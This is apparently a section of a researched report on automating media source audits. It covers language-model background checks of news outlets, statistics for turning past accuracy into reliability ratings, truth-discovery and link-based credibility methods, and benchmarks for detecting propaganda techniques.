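Schlichtkrull tested how much of a background check a language model could write. The test used 6,709 human-written checks from Media Bias/Fact Check, with the ratings removed. Media Bias/Fact Check had covered only 29 of the 40 sources that came up in a later part of the study, and nine of those entries were incomplete or lacked crucial information.

The system worked in three steps.

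1. The model wrote a first draft from the outlet's name alone. Its instructions were to be brief and to leave out anything it didn't know.
2. Software ran a fixed set of Google searches about the outlet's ownership, funding, general description, political leaning, failed fact-checks and retractions. It kept the top 30 results for each. It threw out Media Bias/Fact Check and every website that linked to it, since these could give away the answers.
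3. A smaller model picked out answers from the results, and the main model added them to its draft.

In early trials, the fixed searches worked better than searches the main model wrote itself. Those trials used models from early 2024, and the result may not hold for agents that can read one page and then decide where to look next.

To score the results, Schlichtkrull used 42 templates, such as "_ owns [outlet]" and "[outlet] is funded through _". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, filled in the blanks from the human-written check, which produced a list of facts. It then judged whether the model's check supported each fact, contradicted it or did not address it. This gives two measures:

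fact recall = facts on which the two checks agree ÷ all facts on the list

error rate = facts that one check supports and the other contradicts ÷ all facts on the list

Suppose a human-written check of a newspaper contains 20 facts. If the model's version agrees with five, contradicts one and leaves out 14, its fact recall is 25% and its error rate is 5%.

| Model | Recall without search | Recall with search | Errors without search | Errors with search |
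| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.4% | 25.1% | 10.4% | 10.7% |

Searching helped GPT-3.5 a little and Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, hardly at all. It did not reduce either model's errors. Both models fell short mostly by leaving facts out, but of the facts they did cover, GPT-3.5 contradicted the human-written check on about one in five and Llama 3 on about three in ten.

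Schlichtkrull read ten of GPT-3.5's checks closely. Seven left out a name, such as the editor's, which was the most common omission. Three left out failed fact-checks, and two left out sources of funding. Some checks also included irrelevant material. The one on The Guardian correctly identified the Scott Trust as the owner, but devoted much of its space to the trust's apology for the newspaper founders' links to slavery. It did not explain that the trust exists to protect the paper's independence, which is what a reader deciding whether to believe an article would most want to know about the owner.

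### Whether the checks help people and chatbots

To test whether incomplete checks could still be useful, Schlichtkrull ran two experiments with 11 researchers, from PhD students to assistant professors, who worked on subjects such as automated fact-checking and hate speech. The experiments used 20 questions, half on controversial subjects and half on known misinformation. For each question, Schlichtkrull chose two documents that disagreed, both from the first page of Google results. One question was whether Syria had complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the documents came from SANA and The Guardian.

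In the first experiment, each researcher answered ten questions, some with background checks from GPT-3.5 with search and some without. They then rated the task from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult).

| Measure | With checks | Without checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty of deciding which source to trust | 1.95 | 2.88 |
| Difficulty of answering the question | 2.24 | 2.81 |
| Had enough information | 78.2% | 70.9% |

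Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Some participants without a check looked up the sources online themselves, which suggests that the checks saved other participants that work. However, the experiment measured how hard the decision felt, not whether it was correct. A confidently worded check that named the wrong owner would also make the decision feel easier.

The second experiment tested whether background checks improve a chatbot's answers. GPT-4 answered each of the other ten questions from one document and then from the opposing one, both with and without a background check. Its instructions always asked it to explain whether the user should trust the source, so without a check it had to do this from memory. The 11 researchers each compared the 20 pairs of answers. In these 220 comparisons, they preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the answer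 without it 26 times, and rated the two equally good 29 times. They also rated the answers with checks less misleading, at 1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale.

The researchers were much less sure that the checks helped them understand the topic. Asked which answer gave a better understanding, they chose the one with the check 69 times and the one without it 56 times, and called it a tie 95 times. Schlichtkrull reports this difference as significant, but if the ties are left out, coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. For sources that Schlichtkrull considered trustworthy, the advantage in understanding disappeared, but the researchers still preferred answers with checks. People seem to like answers that include information about the source, whether or not they learn more from them. The experiments had only 11 participants, all of them specialists,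 so they are weak evidence of how ordinary readers would react.

### MEDIAREF

In July 2026 Nichols and colleagues published a larger set of measurements with newer models. Live search results change from day to day, which makes it hard to compare systems fairly. MEDIAREF avoids this by giving every model the same fixed collection of 21,921 web documents, covering 200 outlets chosen at random from Schlichtkrull's test data. The models follow nearly the same steps as in the earlier study.

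| Model | Recall without documents | Recall with documents | Errors with documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.9% | 28.2% | 8.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.8% |
| mistral-7b | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.4% |

Recall for all eight models, with or without documents, was between about 24% and 30%. The documents should have made the task easier than a real audit, because they included the available web pages that the human checkers had cited. Much of the necessary evidence was therefore available, but the models did not report it, either because retrieval failed to select the right passages or because the models failed to use them.

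The clearest improvement was in the error rate. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, contradicted the human-written checks on about 5% of facts, while most of the other models did so on 7% to 10%. Nichols and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to make fewer factual mistakes when working from retrieved documents. Nobody has run the leading models of late 2026 on MEDIAREF, and the method doesn't let a model follow up on what it finds, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current agents could do.

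Although gpt-5-mini made fewer errors, its checks were no better to read. Two of the researchers rated 108 checks from four models without knowing which model had written each one. They scored gpt-5-mini's checks lowest for relevance, for how much they told readers about a source's credibility, and for how easily readers could verify them. Its checks were also the longest, with a median of 458 words against 194 for gpt-4o-mini. Part of the extra length came from comments on the evidence, including the kind of caution a good auditor needs. For example, one check included a note that a list of Democratic candidates on a news site did not prove that the site had endorsed them.

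Other failures came from the way the system revises its drafts. Mistral's model replaced the opening points of one check, including the outlet's owner and funding, with "1-9: Same as previous response", and it lost information in a similar way in six other checks. A check on a Boston television station first reported no notable failed fact-checks and later mentioned that the station had been cited for distorting facts. Both statements stayed because of the rule against deletions.

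Checks on local newspapers scored worst. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much readers could learn about credibility from a check, 71% of the checks on 34 local outlets scored 1 or less. For The Jackson Sun, one model wrote that there was no public record of failed fact-checks. This may only mean that no fact-checker has ever looked at the paper, even though it sounds like praise.

### Why recall is so low

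Scores of 26% or 30% make the models look worse than they were, because the model doing the scoring makes mistakes. When Schlichtkrull compared the human-written checks with themselves, which should give 100% recall and no errors, the scoring model reported 84.1% recall and 3.4% errors. If 84.1% is treated as the maximum, GPT-3.5's 26.1% becomes about 31%. Scoring mistakes probably account for some of gpt-5-mini's errors too.

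Length is another reason. The prompt asked for a brief check, and GPT-3.5's checks averaged 176 tokens, while the human-written ones averaged 477. However well the model chose what to include, its checks were too short to cover everything in the human-written ones.

The templates also miss many facts. In ten checks that Schlichtkrull inspected by hand, they captured 59.8% on average. Most of the missing facts took more than one step to find, such as which other outlets a parent company owned. These facts are not on the list, so they don't affect the score. An agent would therefore get no credit for the most important finding about the Courier, that the publisher's director also ran a firm that worked for the developer.

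Similarly, the error rate counts only contradictions of facts on the list, so a model isn't penalized for inventing an award or a donor that the human checker never mentioned. The scoring also assumes that the human checker was right. Media Bias/Fact Check wrote that the conspiracy site Natural News made its money from online advertising, while GPT-3.5 wrote that the money came mainly from selling health supplements. Someone would have to look at the site's finances to find out which is correct.

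### Evidence about the evidence

Every line of a background check relies on sources that would each need a check of their own. Schlichtkrull accepts that this regress has no natural end.

Some computer scientists have tried to judge sources by how well they agree with one another. Yin and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a website is trustworthy if it provides many true pieces of information, and that a piece of information is probably true if many trustworthy websites provide it. Software can start by giving every site the same trust score, then update the scores for claims and sites in turn until they settle. Dong and colleagues showed in 2009 that copying can defeat this method. Suppose eight sites reprint an owner's press release, and two reporters independently find that it is false. The software rates the release as true because more sites carry it, then raises the trust scores of those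 eight sites. An owner who wants a clean background check could set up such copies on purpose.

Schlichtkrull replies that a background check can only extend the trust a reader already has in some sources to others. Readers trust different sources and want different amounts of proof, so Schlichtkrull suggests an interactive check in which they can follow the links behind any statement until they reach something they accept. This is a reasonable answer for someone who trusts a company register or a court. It helps less when a reader's trusted sources all belong to the same owner, since that reader could follow every link and end up back at those sources.

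In practice, the regress is less of a problem when a statement goes against the interest of whoever made it. The site what-is-fracking.com looked neutral, but its copyright notice identified the American Petroleum Institute as the publisher. A reader can believe the notice without investigating it further, because the institute had nothing to gain from falsely claiming the site.

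## Turning past accuracy into a reliability rating

A track record is the accuracy of a source's past claims, predictions and corrections. For plain factual claims it comes down to a fraction:

error rate = false claims ÷ claims checked

Calculating a reliability rating from past accuracy takes only simple division, but someone first has to decide what to count in each number, and those decisions can affect the rating as much as the quality of the reporting does.

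### Deciding what counts

The random sample should cover everything the outlet published in a given period. An agent that picks the easiest claims to check will fill its sample with dates and football scores. An auditor that deliberately samples one subject more heavily has to correct for that when calculating the overall error rate. About 8% of the claims sampled from the Calder Ferry Courier were wrong, but a quarter of the sampled articles were about the warehouse park, where the error rate was 22.5%, compared with 3.4% for other subjects. If the park takes up only 5% of what the Courier publishes, the paper's overall error rate is 0.95 × 3.4% + 0.05 × 22.5%, or about 4.4%.

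Someone also has to judge which claims are true, and some stay unresolved even with good documents. Dropping them favors outlets whose reporting is hard to check, so it is safer to report the error rate as a range. If 9 of 300 claims are false and 15 are unresolved, the error rate is between 3% and 8%.

Quotations are hard to score because "The minister said that crime had fallen" is accurate if the minister said so, even if crime rose. An auditor that penalized outlets for every false statement they quote would give fact-checking sites very low scores. If it never penalized them, an outlet could publish any falsehood without penalty by finding someone to say it. One workable rule is to count a quoted falsehood against the outlet only when the article or its headline presents it as true.

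The rating should count factual claims, including figures in opinion columns, but not opinions such as "the plan is a disgrace." For vague claims, Forethought's tracker would average the scores of the plausible meanings. An auditor could also exclude vague claims, provided it reports how many. Otherwise, an outlet could look reliable just because most of its claims were too vague to score.

An auditor should report how often an outlet is wrong separately from how many of its errors it corrects and how quickly. Counting each published correction as an error penalizes outlets for admitting mistakes, while leaving corrected errors out of the rate ignores everyone who read only the first version. The auditor also has to decide whether minor errors, such as a misspelled name, count as much as serious ones, such as an invented death from a vaccine.

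### Why failed fact-checks mislead

Counting a source's failed fact-checks takes little work, since professionals have already done the checking. But fact-checkers naturally choose claims that look doubtful and that many people have seen, so the count may not reflect the source's overall accuracy.

Suppose a national newspaper makes 10,000 checkable claims a year, and 300 (3%) of them are false. Fact-checkers read it every day and catch one in ten of its false claims, so it gets 30 failed fact-checks. A small website makes 1,000 claims, and 100 (10%) of them are false. Fact-checkers rarely look at it and catch one in a hundred, so it gets one failed fact-check. The newspaper has 30 times as many failed fact-checks as the website, even though its error rate is less than a third as high.

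Dividing an outlet's failed fact-checks by its total fact-checks doesn't show how often it is wrong, because the checked claims aren't typical. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* tested a model on a random sample of 508 verdicts by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, which had rated 292 of the claims "mostly false" or worse. That share reflects which claims PolitiFact chooses to check, so readers can't use it to estimate how often any politician or newspaper is wrong. A failed fact-check is still good evidence about the particular claim, and about whether the outlet corrected it.

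### What 300 claims can show

Suppose an auditor takes a random sample of 300 claims from each of two outlets and checks them all correctly. Outlet A has 9 false claims (3%) and Outlet B has 18 (6%). This difference is not enough to conclude that B is twice as unreliable.

Another 300 claims would have given slightly different numbers, though. A Wilson interval is a range of true error rates that fit the sample reasonably well, and it works better than the usual plus-or-minus range when errors are rare. For an observed error rate p in n claims, its ends are

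(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives about 1.6% to 5.6% for A and 3.8% to 9.3% for B, so the two intervals overlap. Overlap alone does not prove that the outlets are equally good. A direct calculation puts the difference between them at anything from about −0.3 to 6.3 percentage points, so B is probably worse, but the sample is slightly too small to rule out a tie.

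### A checker that makes mistakes

No real checker is perfect. Suppose an AI model catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Statisticians call the 80% its sensitivity. Its specificity, the share of true claims that it correctly passes, is 95%. The share of claims it flags is then

flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

If 3% of outlet A's claims and 6% of outlet B's are false, a checker that flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones will flag 0.8 × 3% + 0.05 × 97% = 7.25% of A's claims and 0.8 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 9.5% of B's. B's error rate is twice A's, but its flag rate is only about 1.3 times as high. Most claims in both outlets are true, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. About two-thirds of A's flags and half of B's are mistakes by the checker.

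Rearranging the formula recovers the original figures:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 3%, and the same calculation gives 6% for B. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it when AI models grade other AI models' answers.

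The correction removes the bias on average, but dividing by 0.75 makes random error in the flagged share a third larger, and false alarms add more. With 300 claims from each outlet, the corrected difference is 3 percentage points, give or take about 6. Distinguishing a 3-point difference from zero would take roughly 365 claims per outlet with a perfect checker and about 1,160 with this one, even if the auditor knew the checker's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

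In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have already checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which judged whether items from different scientific reviews were similar, using 164 pairs that people had labelled. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. This specificity is good, but with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true rate of false alarms (dissimilar pairs judged similar) could be between about 1% and 9%.

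That range is wide enough to put A and B in the wrong order. Suppose A publishes many exclusives, and the checker wrongly flags 8% of A's true claims instead of 5% because it finds no second source for the exclusives. A's flagged share rises to about 10.2%, which the standard correction turns into an error rate of 6.9%. A then looks less accurate than B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal when an AI judge graded two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for coin tosses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Using one shared correction for both models could produce a confident result that ranked the worse model higher. An auditor therefore needs human-checked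 claims from each outlet it compares, or at least from each type of outlet, which reduces the savings from automation.

If the checker flags nothing, the formula gives an impossible error rate, about −7% with the figures above. The outlet may be excellent, or the checker may miss the kind of mistake the outlet makes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that a judge's report of zero errors sets no upper bound on the true number unless people check independently.

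### Estimating trust and truth together

Truth discovery is the name for methods, such as the one by Yin and colleagues, that need no outside checker because they estimate trust in sources and the truth of claims from each other. In the basic version of the 2007 method, the two rules are

trust in a site = average probability of its claims

probability of a claim = 1 − the product of (1 − trust) over all sites that make it

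Suppose three sites give the same opening date for a bridge, and the software starts each site with a trust score of 0.6. The date gets a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.94. This raises the average probability of each site's claims, so the software trusts all three sites more in the next round.

The multiplication is valid only if the sites found the date independently. If two of them copied it from the third, there is only one source, and the probability should have stayed at 0.6. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a real case of such copying in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, where a premature obituary of Steve Jobs spread from source to source.

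Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, illustrate the damage with five sources that list where well-known computer scientists work. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with a few slips. These are three of the entries:

| Researcher | Source 1 (correct) | Source 2 | Sources 3, 4 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
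| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |

A majority vote gets all three wrong. Weighting the votes by estimated accuracy makes the problem worse, because the copiers agree with the winning answers, which makes them look like the most accurate sources. When the software ignores the copies, the correct answers for Dewitt and Halevy win by two votes to one. The vote on Carey is a three-way tie, and the software picks source 1's answer because source 1 has been right more often elsewhere.

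The software detects copying mainly through shared mistakes. Careful sources often agree because there is only one right answer, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under the model that Dong and colleagues use, one shared correct answer raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 1.2, while one shared wrong answer raises them by a factor of about 400. For a yes-or-no claim, which has only one possible wrong answer, a shared wrong answer raises the odds by a factor of only about four. Copied figures and names are therefore much easier to spot than a copied verdict such as "the minister lied".

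The researchers tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer-science books, often incorrectly. They compared the results with the author names on the covers of 100 books chosen at random.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Vote that discounts copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

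The estimates of trust were less dependable than the estimates of truth. For the 46 shops that listed more than ten of the 100 books, the average accuracy was 54%. A version of the method by Yin and colleagues estimated it at 91%, while the best version by Dong and colleagues estimated it at 61%. An auditor that published the 91% figure would badly overrate the shops, even though many of its answers about individual books would be right.

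Book authorship is also an easier subject than news, because it doesn't change and anyone can check the cover. In a breaking story, most outlets may honestly repeat the same early police statement, and the one reporter who contradicts it will look unreliable until the facts come out. Copying is also harder to detect if the copier adds its own material. In a simulation with 25 other sources, six false sources that copied only half of their entries were enough to overturn one true answer.

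### Giving recent articles more weight

An outlet's accuracy can change, so old errors should count for less. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, from July 2026, tested this on 300 websites and 25,141 articles. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 100 of the sites high in credibility, 100 medium and 100 low.

The system received the articles and their dates but not the name of the site. A Llama 3.3 model compared each article with Google search results and labelled it factual, mixed or misleading. It also looked for political bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. The software then gave every article a weight:

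weight = 1 ÷ (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the newest year had a weight of 1, one from the year before had 1/2, and one from nine years before had 1/10. The software added up the weights under each label, converted the totals to shares, and passed the shares to a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a rating.

With the weights, accuracy rose from 90% to 95% in predicting a site's factual reporting grade, and from 83.4% to 88.4% in predicting its credibility rating. On 60 sites whose articles were newer than the Llama model, the system got 92% right, while GPT-5.5, which rated the same sites from memory, got about 56%. So reading a sample of articles helps with sites that a model does not know.

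It is less clear that the dates caused the improvement. In the factual reporting test, the version without weights used the number of articles under each label, while the version with weights used shares. A careful outlet with 16 factual articles out of 18 and a poor one with 16 out of 60 have the same factual count but different shares, whether or not the shares are weighted by date. CBS Sports, one of the sites whose grade the weighted version corrected, had 16 factual articles out of 18. Its grade moved from "mostly factual" to "high", although the weights raised its factual share only from 89% to 90%.

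The formula also halves the weight of an article from 31 December as soon as the site publishes something on 1 January. The effect can be severe for small samples. The site act.tv had five articles, four from 2016 and one from 2025. The newest carried 71% of the total weight, and when the model wrongly labelled it factual, the site's rating moved from medium to high. Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low, came out high because the sample held a single, accurate article. The system made no errors on sites with eight or more articles. Eight articles can be enough to guess which of three broad groups a site belongs to, but as the arithmetic for outlets A and B shows, they provide very little information about an error rate of a few percent.

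The articles were not a random sample either. For 111 of the sites, they came from existing research collections, including one built from PolitiFact's choices, so the results partly reflect the fact-checkers' selection.

### Judging a site by its links

Links between sites offer a way to rate an outlet without reading it. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, collected the links in 103 million news articles from August of each year from 2019 to 2022. This gave them a map of 17,057 English-language outlets. They gave outlets that human raters considered reliable a starting value of 1, unreliable ones −1 and all others 0, and then let the values spread along the links:

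score = starting value + d × sum of (share of the linking outlet's links that come here × its score)

The sum covers every outlet that links to the one being rated, and d is a number below 1 that reduces the influence of more distant outlets. Suppose d is 0.4 and an unrated magazine has two incoming links. A newspaper with a score of 1 directs 10% of its links to the magazine, and a hoax site with a score of −1 directs 40% of its links there. The magazine's score is 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.12, so the software classifies it as unreliable. The calculation ignores the magazine's own articles, so a good medical journal that conspiracy sites often cite could also get a low score.

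To test the method, the researchers hid the labels of a fifth of the rated outlets at a time and predicted them from the rest. The main test had 1,630 reliable outlets and 487 unreliable or mixed ones, so calling every outlet reliable would be right 77% of the time. Predictions from incoming links were 82% accurate, while those from outgoing links were only 70% accurate. This suggests that an outlet's reputation among its peers is a better guide to its reliability than its own choice of whom to cite. The scores correlated with NewsGuard's at 0.80, though this fell to about 0.67 when the software could not use the tested outlets' own labels.

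*Mapping the Media Landscape* (Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues, 2024) used the same map to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting grades with 98.1% accuracy. Always guessing "high" would have been right 83.8% of the time. The test also covered only outlets with high or low grades, leaving out the mixed ones, which are the hardest to place.

A larger test suggests that links work best together with text. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mapped between 45 and 51 million websites in each of the last three months of 2024. For 11,520 news sites, it measured how far each method's predictions were, on average, from a combined expert score between 0 and 1.

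| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Same score for every site | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, from the site's name | 0.162 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

GPT-5-mini did barely better than giving every site the average score. The best method cut the error by about a third, but its score for one site was still off by more than half the scale.

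Links also go out of date. Only 19% of them appeared in all three months. In a separate test, a model that used only links to classify sites as credible or not credible was right 73% of the time on the month it had trained on and 47.5% on the next. Most sites in that test were phishing pages or their legitimate counterparts, so links between newspapers may go out of date more slowly. A new outlet that nobody has linked to gets no useful score.

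### Good on sport, bad on health, and recently sold

Suppose an outlet makes 2 false claims in a sample of 200 about sport and 10 in a sample of 50 about health. Its error rate is 1% for sport and 20% for health, and the 95% intervals (0.3% to 3.6% and 11% to 33%) do not overlap. The overall error rate, 12 out of 250 or 4.8%, describes neither subject. It would also fall during the Olympics, when the outlet publishes more sport, even if its health reporting became no more accurate.

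A score based on links cannot rate a site's football and health coverage separately, because football fans who link to the site also raise the score of its health pages. The system from July 2026 also gives each site a single rating. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* notes that human checkers do sometimes warn readers about a source on a single subject, such as health care or a particular advertiser.

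Rating an outlet separately by topic leaves less evidence for each rating. If an auditor splits 300 claims evenly among ten topics, each topic gets 30, and an outlet with no false claims in 30 could still have a true error rate of up to 11%. One remedy is to start each topic at the outlet's overall rate and adjust it as evidence for that topic accumulates. If the overall rate of 4.8% counts as much as 50 claims, a health record of 10 false claims in 50 gives an estimate of (10 + 0.048 × 50) ÷ (50 + 50), or 12.4%, instead of 20%. A topic with only one checked claim, which was false, gets 6.7% instead of 100%. This method makes the health rating look better than the health evidence alone would justify, so readers should also see the raw counts. For subjects where errors can hurt people, it makes more sense to check more claims than to rely on the outlet's accuracy in other subjects.

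The same problem arises over time when a newspaper changes owners. Suppose an auditor checked 100 of a newspaper's claims in each of the past nine years and found that 2% were false. A new owner took over in January, and 6 of the 40 claims checked since then (15%) are false.

| Method | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| All claims count equally | 2.6% |
| Older claims count less, by the formula above | 4.2% |
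| Only claims since the sale | 15% |

Giving older claims less weight moves the rating in the right direction but far too slowly, because the formula adjusts only for the age of claims and not for the sale. A rating based on incoming links would change even more slowly, since thousands of old articles elsewhere would still link to the newspaper. The most informative figure comes from only 40 claims and has a 95% interval of 7% to 29%, but even 7% is well above the old rate.

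An auditor could therefore start a new record on the date of the sale and show the old one beside it. It should keep the old record because an owner with a bad reputation could otherwise erase it by selling the newspaper to a friend. The auditor also has to learn of the sale. When Schlichtkrull looked for gaps in ten model-written background checks, the missing facts included historical events such as a change of owner.

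## Detecting propaganda and persuasive framing in a text

An outlet can mislead readers without publishing a false claim, through what it stresses, what it leaves out and how it words the rest. A track record of accuracy doesn't capture this, so a source-auditing agent also has to examine how each article tries to persuade.

### Persuasion, framing, bias, falsehood and propaganda

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do, including by giving them good evidence. Framing is the choice of what to emphasise and how to word it. Bias is a consistent tendency to favour one side, and a falsehood is a statement that doesn't match the facts. A text can have any of these without the others.

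Suppose a town opens a bus lane on Mill Road. In the first month the buses run six minutes faster, and the road has three crashes, up from two the month before.

| Kind of text | Invented passage | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True but slanted report | "Crashes on Mill Road jumped 50% after the bus lane opened." | The report leaves out the actual numbers and the faster buses |
| False but neutral report | "The bus lane is 900 metres long and cost £2 million." | It cost £1.2 million, and the reporter misread a document |
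| Honest, passionate editorial | "This bus lane is a disgrace. The council ignored 1,400 objections." | The number is right, and the paper labels the article as opinion |
| Public-health appeal | "Flu kills. Protect your grandparents and get your free vaccine this week." | The health service is using fear and urgency to support sound advice |

Software that looks for emotional language would flag the editorial and the flu appeal but would probably pass the two news reports, which are the ones that misinform readers.

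Propaganda is harder to define. In 1938 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a US organisation, defined it as any expression or action deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino et al., 2020) adds that propaganda addresses a large audience, serves a particular group's agenda, and uses faulty reasoning or emotional appeals. The flu appeal fits both descriptions, yet few people would call it propaganda, because in everyday use the word is an accusation. An auditor can more safely name the persuasion technique (the device that sways readers by means other than evidence) and let readers decide how much it matters.

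### Whether the text is enough

Both definitions depend on purpose, which a text often doesn't reveal. Suppose a resident of Calder Ferry writes online, "Our town is dying. Back the warehouse park before it's too late." The developer's public relations firm then posts the same two sentences under 200 invented names. Only the firm is running a covert campaign. To detect the campaign, an agent would need to know when the accounts were created, whether they post at the same times and who pays for them.

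*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes signals in the content, such as emotional appeals, from those in the context, such as a site's reputation. Technique detection uses only the content. An agent can combine it with a background check on the source, but even state ownership of an outlet doesn't prove that a particular article is propaganda.

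Some early researchers avoided the problem by giving every article from an outlet the same label. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) notes that this is unreliable. A propaganda site also publishes weather forecasts, and software trained on such labels may learn to recognise the site's house style rather than propaganda.

### Marking techniques phrase by phrase

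The more careful approach is to find individual propaganda techniques. Its standard test comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams try their software on the same language task. For the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 536 news articles from 49 outlets.

1. They drew up a list of 18 techniques, including loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear and whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy).
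2. Two trained annotators independently marked every phrase in an article that used one of the techniques, and labelled it with that technique as they went.
3. The same two annotators settled their differences with a third person. The organisers then merged or dropped the rarest techniques, which left 14 techniques and 8,981 labelled phrases.
4. The organisers compared each team's output with the human labels.

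The usual score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the software's output that is right, with recall, the share of the human labels that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Software gets partial credit when the phrase it marks only partly matches the one annotators marked. Suppose annotators mark "hysterical campaign" as loaded language, and the software gives that label only to "hysterical". Its precision is 1 because everything it marked is correct, but its recall is 0.53 because it covered 10 of the 19 characters. Its F1 is 0.69. If it had labeled the phrase an appeal to fear, it would have scored zero on any test that requires the right technique.

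In 2020, the best of 44 competing teams scored 0.52 for finding propaganda phrases. When the organisers supplied the phrases and asked teams only to name the technique, the best score was 0.62. The winning system in that test scored 0.77 on loaded language but only 0.08 on a rare category that included the bandwagon appeal ("everyone else is doing it").

The human labels are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about chance, the annotators' agreement with the final labels averaged 0.6. Before they talked, agreement on both the phrase and the technique was much lower, at 0.24 to 0.28, according to the original figures for this collection given in *When Agents Persuade* (2026). People find it easier to judge an article as a whole. In the same paper, pairs of annotators who sorted 200 articles into propaganda and non-propaganda reached 0.81 and 0.85 on a different agreement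 scale.

### How language models perform

*Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested 17 language models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, on which of the 14 techniques each of the 2020 articles contained. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.64. This score isn't directly comparable to the 0.62 from 2020, because the model only had to name the techniques in an article, not locate them.

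Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78% of the techniques that the annotators had found, but 46% of the techniques it named were ones they had not found. Asking for explanations could make this over-flagging much worse. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to explain each choice, its recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95, but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37. This is probably because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any technique, which is a problem for any tool that shows explanations to readers.

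*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, August 2026) ran a harder test, using about 48,000 short passages in English and Arabic and a list of 23 techniques. The models had to decide whether each passage contained any of the techniques, then find the exact phrases that used them and label each phrase with its technique.

| System | Any technique, English | Any technique, Arabic | Phrase and label, English | Phrase and label, Arabic |
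| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better. The low scores for phrases also reflect uncertain labels, since the annotators' agreement with the final labels was only 0.54 in English and 0.55 in Arabic. A small model trained on thousands of examples can learn the annotators' habits, but GPT-5 had only written definitions.

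The average scores hide large differences between techniques.

| Technique | Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole English articles | Small trained model, English passages | Small trained model, Arabic passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Name-calling | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Doubt | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
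| Causal oversimplification | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The 0.94 for loaded language is less impressive than it looks, because most long articles in such a collection probably contain a loaded phrase somewhere. Even Llama 3, the weakest model that Creanga and colleagues tested, scored 0.84. Rare techniques are harder to detect. The small trained model scored zero on 10 of the 11 rarest techniques in the English passages.

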